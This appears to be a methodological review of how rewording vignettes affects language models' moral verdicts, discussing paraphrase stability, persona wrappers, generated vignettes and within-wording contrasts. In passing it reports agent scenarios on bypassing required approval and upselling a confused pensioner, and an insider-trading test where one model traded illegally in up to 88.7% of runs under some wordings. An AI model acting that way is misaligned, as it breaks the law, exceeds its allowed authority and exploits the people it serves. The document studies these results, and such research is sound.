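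The evidence does not establish Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models they tested are not capable of complex moral reasoning. In a close dilemma, a small change to the prompt can change the answer of a model that weighs the considerations. The 70-billion-parameter model was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. When one option simply killed people and the other spared them, it chose correctly 99% of the time with the original labels.

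Their advice to balance the positions of the options and report results for several prompts is sound, and it applies to newer models too. Free rewriting can undo the balancing. If a rewriting model puts the more dramatic outcome last because it makes a better story, position and severity vary together again.

### Scenarios that depend on what they leave out

In some vignettes, the crucial detail is missing on purpose. Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, published in October 2026, wrote 400 messages from people who cannot use rights or services that they formally have. A stateless person, for example, may risk detention by going to the police. The tested model has to infer the constraint from the message and give advice that the person can follow. This is not an experiment with matched cells, but each message has to control precisely how much it reveals. Iranmanesh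 and colleagues followed four rules:

- **Sufficiency:** someone familiar with the situation can work out the hidden constraint from the message.
- **Naturalness:** a person in that situation might really write it.
- **Opacity:** the message never states the constraint.
- **Non-thematicity:** the message avoids the words that name the situation, so that a model cannot succeed by matching keywords.

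Sufficiency and opacity conflict, since a clue that helps the reader also brings the message closer to stating the answer. The researchers first tried to automate the writing with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, using multi-step pipelines, adversarial generation, and prompts with examples, but they rejected the output of every method. Some messages stated the constraint outright. Others hid it so well that a reader from the region could not have worked it out. The rest read like an outsider's description because they explained conditions that people regard as normal and so rarely explain.

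One scenario concerns a woman with lasting injuries from genital cutting. In the human-written message, she describes pain when urinating and adds that this was normal for all the girls in Somalia. In the model-written version, she recalls being held down as a child and asks whether that explains her symptoms, so the tested model would no longer need to infer the connection.

Another published pair, about a student who may be unable to return to the United States after a parent's funeral, is less convincing. The researchers criticise the generated message for being too explicit, but the human-written one begins with "Travel ban" and later mentions a single-entry visa. They also give no failure rates for the generated messages, which they judged themselves without a blind comparison. The human-written messages were not all good enough either, and the researchers kept 400 of the 441 they wrote.

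The experiment is good evidence that two strong models had trouble writing such messages from scratch in 2026. Paraphrasing a finished message is easier, but models could make the same mistakes. For example, a model trying to clarify the woman's message may well explain what happened to her.

### Using a validated vignette word for word

The safest choice for a vignette already tested on people is to leave its text unchanged. The cells remain matched, the factor keeps its strength, and the human answers remain a valid comparison. If a model's answers differ from people's, a rewrite can't have caused the difference.

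Careful paraphrasing may have little effect on the results. *HumanStudy-Bench* tested paraphrases that kept every entity, quantity and response option, as well as versions that anonymised the material. Both changed the score for reproducing the human results by at most 5.2 percentage points. The test covered only one easy and one hard study, so it does not show that other vignettes would be equally stable. It also does not support freer rewriting, which keeps none of the entities, quantities or response options fixed.

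Another disadvantage of a published vignette is that the model may have seen it, and discussions of its results, during training. *HumanStudy-Bench* partly tested this problem with a well-known vignette by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which a company chairman starts a programme that will either harm or help the environment as a side effect. People tend to call the harm intentional but not the help. One model identified the source in every run and another in only 5% of runs, yet both reproduced the human pattern almost perfectly. Evidently, a model did not need to identify the source to reproduce the pattern, though it can be influenced by text that it cannot identify.

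The main drawback of using a vignette verbatim is that the result holds for only one wording. In the two-cell example, a single shared wording leaves a standard error of 5.7 points. Suppose the original text shows an effect of 10 points. By running it ten thousand times, a researcher could measure that text's effect very precisely, but the 95% interval for the average effect over other wordings would still run from about −1 to 21 points. The researcher could say that authority reduces blame in this story as written, but not that it does so in general.

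A researcher who asks only whether a model reproduces a published human result on the original materials needs only those materials. Lin sets a higher standard for the claim that a model simulates people. The match with human data has to survive changes in the prompt and task that preserve the construct. Testing this requires further wordings in which the cells stay matched and the factor keeps its strength.

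## Rewording a vignette while keeping its structure

The table lists four ways to vary the text of a vignette study, from the least intrusive to the most.

| What changes | What stays fixed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wrapper | Every word of the vignette | Whether a finding depends on the role, persona or instructions |
| The wording of the whole scenario | The events, numbers and factor levels | Whether a finding holds across tellings of one story |
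| The narration or the form of the answer | The underlying conflict | Whether a finding depends on how the story is told or how the model has to respond |
| The story itself | A written specification | Whether a finding holds across many stories |

### Changing only the wrapper

This option keeps the advantages of using a vignette word for word, provided that each wrapper goes around every cell.

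Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, tested rewording with a questionnaire instead of a vignette. Five models completed a 20-question scale of abortion stigma on behalf of 627 invented women, who varied in age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. The prompt told the model to answer as a "thoughtful, emotionally aware woman". Because that phrase could affect the answers, the researchers repeated some comparisons with a neutral instruction, keeping the questions and answer options the same.

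Among real patients who answered the scale, Black women worried less about being judged than White women did. Four of the five models reversed this pattern by a statistically significant margin under the original instruction, and three did under the neutral one. The gap between Black and White personas shrank from 0.17 to 0.004 points (on a scale from 0 to 3) for Llama-3.1-70B and grew from 0.22 to 0.41 for OSS-20B. On the questions about self-judgment, GPT-5.4's gap changed direction, from −0.09 to 0.30.

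Sharma and colleagues generously conclude that the main directions persisted. But the repeat changed the sample as well as the instruction. The original analysis covered all 627 women, while the repeat compared groups of 100 answers about women who were identical except for one trait, so the new results may hold only for that profile. Running both instructions on the same women would have isolated the instruction's effect.

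Harada (2026), in *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, changed only the persona's format. Gemini 2.5 Flash played a person with symptoms and chose one of ten action codes, from A0 (rest and wait) to A9 (call an ambulance). One format described the person in a short paragraph, and the other listed attributes as in a form, such as "budget=tight". Over 8 to 10 runs of each prompt, the two formats led to different codes 79% to 82% of the time.

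Much of that mismatch rate is noise. Under a single format, the most common code accounted for 37% to 57% of runs on average. Two runs of the same prompt cannot agree more often than that, so at least 43% to 63% of same-prompt pairs would also have disagreed. For the moderately severe vignettes, subtracting this minimum leaves at most 39 percentage points attributable to the format at temperature 0 and 22 at temperature 1. The rate also counts "drive to the emergency department" and "call an ambulance" as a complete disagreement.

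The two formats may not have described the same person either. In Harada's abridged example, the paragraph says the person tends to hesitate unless the situation feels serious. The list has no such entry and instead gives medium anxiety and medium trust in healthcare. A hesitant person might reasonably choose a different action.

In an early version of the experiment, the model answered both formats in one batch, with its earlier answers in context, and all 40 pairs of answers matched. In separate runs, the mismatch rates across three replications were 0%, 8% and 46%. Each wording therefore needs its own request, with no earlier answers in context.

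A wrapper can also change individual findings while barely affecting the average. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) used the HumanStudy-Bench platform to run 12 published experiments on ten models, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the differences between conditions matched the human ones. Telling the models to act as human participants raised the score by more than 0.02 for 15 of 45 hypotheses and lowered it by more than 0.02 for another 15, while the overall average fell slightly. Changes as small as 0.02 may partly reflect noise, but a researcher interested in one hypothesis cannot rely on the average over all 45.

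Changing the wrapper cannot show whether a finding depends on the story's own words. Fifty wrappers around one vignette still test one vignette.

### Using every paraphrase in every cell

To find out whether a result survives retelling, a researcher has to paraphrase the scenario itself and use each paraphrase at every factor level. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, did this with three scenarios in which a model acts as an agent and makes one decision:

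- **Chemical spill:** an engineer asks the agent to stop a leak, but its instructions require a manager's approval.
- **Smart-home upgrade:** the agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who earlier declined one because of the cost.
- **Financial service:** a user asks about data policies, and the agent can answer directly or, as its instructions prefer, only link to the policy.

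Each scenario had five paraphrases and five levels of escalation. In the smart-home scenario, for example, the extra cost rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. A third factor, dominance, had three levels. In one, the ambiguous condition, both choices were defensible. In the other two, extra information made one choice better for everyone involved, and everyone in authority permitted that choice.

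The ambiguous condition had 5 × 5 = 25 cells with 100 runs per cell, and the other two conditions together had 50 cells with 20 runs per cell. That makes 3,500 runs per scenario and 10,500 per model. The researchers tested nine models at temperature 0.7, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each cell they recorded the verdict rate, which is the share of runs in which the model took a particular action, such as stopping the leak.

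At a single escalation level, the verdict rate differed between paraphrases by as much as 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the steadiest model by this measure. The largest gap exceeded 50 points for each of the other eight models. Each figure is the largest of 15 gaps (five levels in each of three scenarios), so it is a poor guide to the typical gap. But sampling noise cannot explain gaps this large. With 100 runs per cell and a true rate of 50% under every paraphrase, the largest of 15 gaps would be around 20 points.

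Libert and colleagues summarise the effect of wording in a stability score. Let $p_{jk}$ be the verdict rate at escalation level $j$ under paraphrase $k$, and $\bar{p}_j$ the average over the $K$ paraphrases. The variance between paraphrases at that level is

$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{jk}-\bar{p}_j)^2$$

With $n$ runs per cell, they subtract the variance that run-to-run noise would produce, average over the $J$ levels and compare the result with the largest possible variance:

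$$S = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\max\bigl(0,\; s_j^2-\bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j)/n\bigr)}{v_{\max}}}$$

For five paraphrases, $v_{\max}$ is 0.30. A score of 1 means that wording has no detectable effect.

If the verdict rates for five wordings at one level are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, their average is 0.6 and their variance is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16)/4 = 0.30. The noise correction is 0.6 × 0.4/100 = 0.0024, so the stability at this level is $1 - \sqrt{0.2976/0.30}$, or about 0.004. Within each wording, the model makes the same choice every time, so the average rate of 60% describes none of the five.

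Three other scores use the same data:

- **Monotonicity** tests whether the average verdict rate moves in one direction as the stakes rise. It divides the net change from the lowest level to the highest by the total movement along the way, with a correction for noise. Rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 70% have a net change of 50 points and a total movement of 70, which gives about 0.71 before the correction.
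- **Decisiveness** is $D = 1-\frac{4}{J}\sum_j \bar{p}_j(1-\bar{p}_j)$. It is 1 if every average rate is 0% or 100%, and 0 if every one is 50%.
- **Pareto viability** is $P = 2c-1$, where $c$ is the share of correct choices when one option is better for everyone.

The overall score is the geometric mean, $C = (S \cdot M \cdot D \cdot \max(0,P))^{1/4}$, so it is zero if any component is zero.

Libert and colleagues interpret a low decisiveness score as a sign that the same prompt gets opposite verdicts about half the time. In the example above, the same prompt never gets opposite verdicts, yet decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.04. The formula averages over paraphrases first, so an effect of wording can look like random variation in the verdicts. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 in the financial scenario, and wording may partly explain this too. Calculating the score separately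 for each paraphrase would fix the flaw.

Average overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6, but a model's score in one scenario poorly predicted its score in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical spill and 0.21 on the financial service. Three scenarios are too few to show how often wording would matter this much in other decisions.

The dominance conditions show why stability is not enough. In the financial scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the user directly almost every time in the ambiguous cells, so it received the maximum score for decisiveness. But it kept answering directly after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the user asked to read the policy online, and its Pareto viability was only 0.43.

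### Whether five paraphrases can be morally identical

The 99-point gap is a failure of the model only if the paraphrases give it the same reasons to act. The paper asserts that they do but reports no independent ratings to support this. Strict equivalence is probably impossible to prove when a whole scenario is rewritten, because many of its sentences affect how urgent, risky or permissible an action seems.

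An additional experiment with an older insider-trading scenario strengthens this concern. Libert and colleagues changed seven kinds of detail separately and measured how strongly each affected the decisions of four models, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The effects were 0.11 to 0.16 for the names of the AI system, its manager, its tools and the traded stock, 0.20 to 0.25 for company names and formatting, and above 0.53 for wording and sentence structure. Rewording thus had the largest effect, and it is much harder for a reader to confirm that new sentences are irrelevant than that a manager's name is.

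In the financial scenario, the instructions permit the agent to disclose details but discourage it unless necessary. "Avoid giving details unless you have to" and "Where possible, refer users to the policy" could both pass as paraphrases of that rule, although the first sounds stricter. A model that is about equally likely to disclose or withhold could reasonably act differently under the two wordings.

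Before any model runs, raters could score each paraphrase on how firmly the instructions discourage the action, how urgent the problem seems and how much harm is likely. If one paraphrase's scores differ clearly from the others, the researcher can revise it.

The results can also suggest whether a paraphrase changed the vignette's meaning, though they aren't a reason to discard it afterwards. If one wording makes all nine models more willing to disclose, it may contain a stronger reason to do so. A difference in meaning is less likely to be the whole explanation if the wording makes some models more willing and others less. The cells with a clearly better option are also useful evidence, because they use the same five paraphrases. GPT-5.4 had a Pareto viability of 1.0 in the financial scenario, so its unstable verdicts in the ambiguous cells probably didn't come from misunderstanding one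 of the paraphrases.

### Changing the narration or the form of the answer

A researcher can go further and keep only the underlying conflict. In the Reddit study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used two kinds of point-of-view rewrite, which changed about 24% of verdicts overall. One kept the first-person narrator but removed the forum's style and vocabulary, and changed 21.3% of verdicts. The other used the third person and changed 27.3%, so the change of narrator may account for only about six percentage points.

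The researchers acknowledge that even these rewrites can subtly change who seems responsible, how visible someone's intentions are and how distant the people seem.

They also left 100 posts unaltered and changed how four models had to answer. Originally, the models gave a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) changed 22.5%. Rerunning the original prompt changed about 8%. Using the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

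When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, 55% of the results changed. The share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, and many replies gave no verdict. This is a different task, since a person given a story without a question may reasonably offer advice or sympathy. The replies were also hard to sort into verdicts. Two people who classified a sample with many ambiguous replies agreed on only 66% of them.

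Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the answer matters more than anything else they varied. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the 100 posts were split equally among four kinds of verdict. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The 100 posts therefore included a larger share of borderline cases than the full collection.

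A vignette study should treat the narrator and the form of the answer as factors and report a result for each level. Averaging over "verdict first" and "explanation first" would mix two ways of making a decision.

### Generating new vignettes from a specification

The most intrusive method keeps none of the original text. The researcher specifies what each vignette must contain, and a model writes a new story to fit. This can show whether a finding extends beyond one story, provided that the new stories follow the specification.

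In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026) tested this with descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. They started from a psychological theory with five components: the trauma memory, triggers, negative beliefs, a sense of current threat and unhelpful coping strategies. For each of 500 invented patients, a program randomly switched components and the causal links between them on or off. It also gave each active link a weight that set how prominent the writing model should make it. The model wrote a case of 500 to 700 words, checked it for each required link and added sentences for any that were missing.

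For comparison, the same models wrote cases without the map of components and links, and others from demographic details alone. The eleven models wrote 16,500 vignettes across the three conditions. Two doctors rated 330 of them without knowing which condition each came from. They rated importance at an average of 2.94 out of 3 for cases written from the full specification and 2.23 for those written from demographics alone. They found a sense of current threat in 86% of the full-specification cases and 19% of the demographics-only cases.

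A model judge that rated 15,000 of the vignettes showed a smaller drop in importance, from 2.82 to 2.54. The judge rated the cases written without the map as slightly clearer, while the doctors rated the full ones as clearer. An evaluator who relied on the judge's quality ratings would therefore have underestimated how much the specification mattered. Asking the judge about each component would have shown the difference, since it found unhelpful coping strategies in 91% of the full cases and 49% of those written from demographics.

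Even the full specification controlled the text only loosely. A judge that saw only the finished case found 75% of the links that the program had switched on, but also 35% of those it had switched off. It found low-weight links slightly more often than high-weight ones, so the weights controlled link strength poorly. If the judge's readings were right and an experiment used a link as a factor, the link would appear in the text 40 percentage points more often when switched on than when switched off, instead of 100. A true effect of 10 points would then be measured as about 4.

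In July 2026, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues described a larger pipeline for moral vignettes in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They crossed 50 types of moral concern, such as harm or harm combined with betrayal, with four settings (personal, professional, societal and relations with outsiders) to make 200 cells. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 vignettes, and an automatic filter rejected 318. The researchers selected 1,000 of the remaining 4,214, aiming for five in each cell.

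The filter used a dictionary that scores words by their moral associations, and the researchers preferred the vignettes that scored highest for the intended concern. This makes the cells easy to tell apart, but it probably also favours stories with loaded words. The same group's earlier comparison of published and new scenarios suggested that such words may help a model identify what matters in a story.

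Neither pipeline produces matched cells automatically. In the moral set, the professional and personal cells contain different stories, so they differ in more than setting. To isolate one factor, a researcher can generate a base story for each specification and have a program insert the factor levels into otherwise identical text. People can then check the finished cells, and an option like Bloom's fixed prompts can give every model the same wording.

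### Comparing the cells within each wording

When every wording appears in every cell, the researcher should calculate the effect separately for each wording before averaging. Let $p_{k,\text{low}}$ and $p_{k,\text{high}}$ be the verdict rates under wording $k$ when the harm is small and large. The contrast for that wording, the average contrast and its standard error are

$$d_k = p_{k,\text{high}}-p_{k,\text{low}}, \qquad \bar{d}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k, \qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{K}}$$

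where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the contrasts. Here are invented results for an agent that can stop a chemical leak:

| Wording | Stops a small leak | Stops a large leak | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| B | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| C | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| D | 60% | 85% | 25 points |
| E | 75% | 90% | 15 points |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

The rates differ by up to 70 points between wordings, so neither 40% nor 60% describes the agent well. The contrasts vary much less because shifts shared by both cells cancel, as in the two-cell example about Dana. Their standard deviation is 5 points and their standard error is 2.2, which gives a 95% interval of about 14 to 26 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing and treated the ten rates as two unrelated groups, the standard error would be 17.7 points and the interval would be about −21 to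 61.

The researcher also needs to know whether the effect varies with the wording. With 100 runs per cell, run-to-run noise alone would give these contrasts a standard deviation of about 6 points. The observed standard deviation is 5 points, so there is no sign that wording changes the effect of harm. If the contrasts had been 60, 50, 0, −10 and 0 points, their average would still have been 20, but the interval would have run from about −20 to 60. The paper should then list all five contrasts, because none of them is close to the average.

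Verdict rates near 0% or 100% can hide an effect. If an agent already stops the small leak 98% of the time, a larger leak can add at most two points, however much the agent takes harm into account. A logistic model, which works with the odds of each choice, reduces this problem but cannot recover an effect when both cells are at exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to find scenarios where the rate has room to rise or fall.

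The same procedure works for more complicated designs. Within each wording, the researcher can estimate a slope across five escalation levels, or estimate an interaction as the difference between two contrasts. With several stories, the researcher first averages the estimates within each story, and the final margin of error has to reflect the variation between stories. Generalizability theory provides the formulas for dividing the variance when wordings, stories and models all vary.

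### Error around a disposition, or no disposition at all

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the large gaps between paraphrases. A model may have an underlying policy but make errors in applying it, some of which depend on the wording. Or it may have no such policy, and the dependence on wording is part of how it decides. They consider both explanations compatible with their data.

Several findings suggest that models have an underlying disposition. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario, monotonicity was at least 0.9, so average verdicts rarely went back and forth as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the smart-home upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Kilov and colleagues found that eight models named similar moral considerations before and after the researchers added irrelevant details, emotional stories or old chat histories.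 The average embedding similarity was 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for answers about unrelated vignettes. This comparison is a weak test, since answers about the same story naturally share vocabulary. A model can name the same considerations and still reach a different verdict.

A steady disposition can also produce large gaps when a dilemma is close. Suppose wording shifts the log-odds of an action by up to 2 in either direction. A model that is otherwise undecided will choose the action between 12% and 88% of the time, depending on the wording. For a model that starts at 99.3%, the same shifts will move the rate only between about 95% and 99.9%. Libert and colleagues designed their ambiguous cells so that both choices were defensible, and this account predicts the largest gaps in such cases. The Reddit results also fit this account, since posts on which a model's verdict varied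 across repeated runs were more likely to get a new verdict after a rewrite.

Rewording seems to affect models' behaviour less in clear cases. In the insider-trading scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law in 27,000 runs with varied wording. But they may have recognised this well-known published scenario and learned to refuse it.

The opposing case rests on the size and pattern of the gaps. Moving a verdict rate from 1% to 99% multiplies the odds by almost 10,000, which is hard to describe as a small error around a stable preference. A model that always acts under three wordings and never under two behaves as if it followed different rules in each version, not as if it were undecided. A company's name is no reason to trade illegally, yet in the insider-trading scenario Llama 3.3 70B never broke the law with some company names and did so in up to 88.7% of runs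 in other variants.

Averaging over more wordings will not settle whether a model has a disposition, because verdict rates from any fixed source of paraphrases have an average, and a large enough sample will approach it either way. The contrasts between versions of a vignette that differ in harm, authority or consent are more informative. If these contrasts stay much the same under every wording, the model has a stable sensitivity to those features, even if its overall willingness to act varies. If they also change in size and direction, the model has little that could be called a disposition. Another test is whether contrasts from one set of stories predict those in new stories with the same conflict.

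The published scores do not include the first of these comparisons, because Libert and colleagues averaged over the five paraphrases before calculating monotonicity. Verdicts that rise with the stakes under one wording and fall under another could still average out to a monotonic trend. The study's crossed design would let researchers calculate monotonicity for each paraphrase. Until they do, the high monotonicity scores are moderate evidence that models respond to the stakes, and the gaps are strong evidence against describing a model by one verdict rate.

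The paper also suggests that the concept of alignment cannot yet be meaningfully applied to agents built on language models. Three scenarios built around close dilemmas cannot support that conclusion. The researchers did not test the paraphrases on people, whose verdicts might shift too, though probably not by 99 points.
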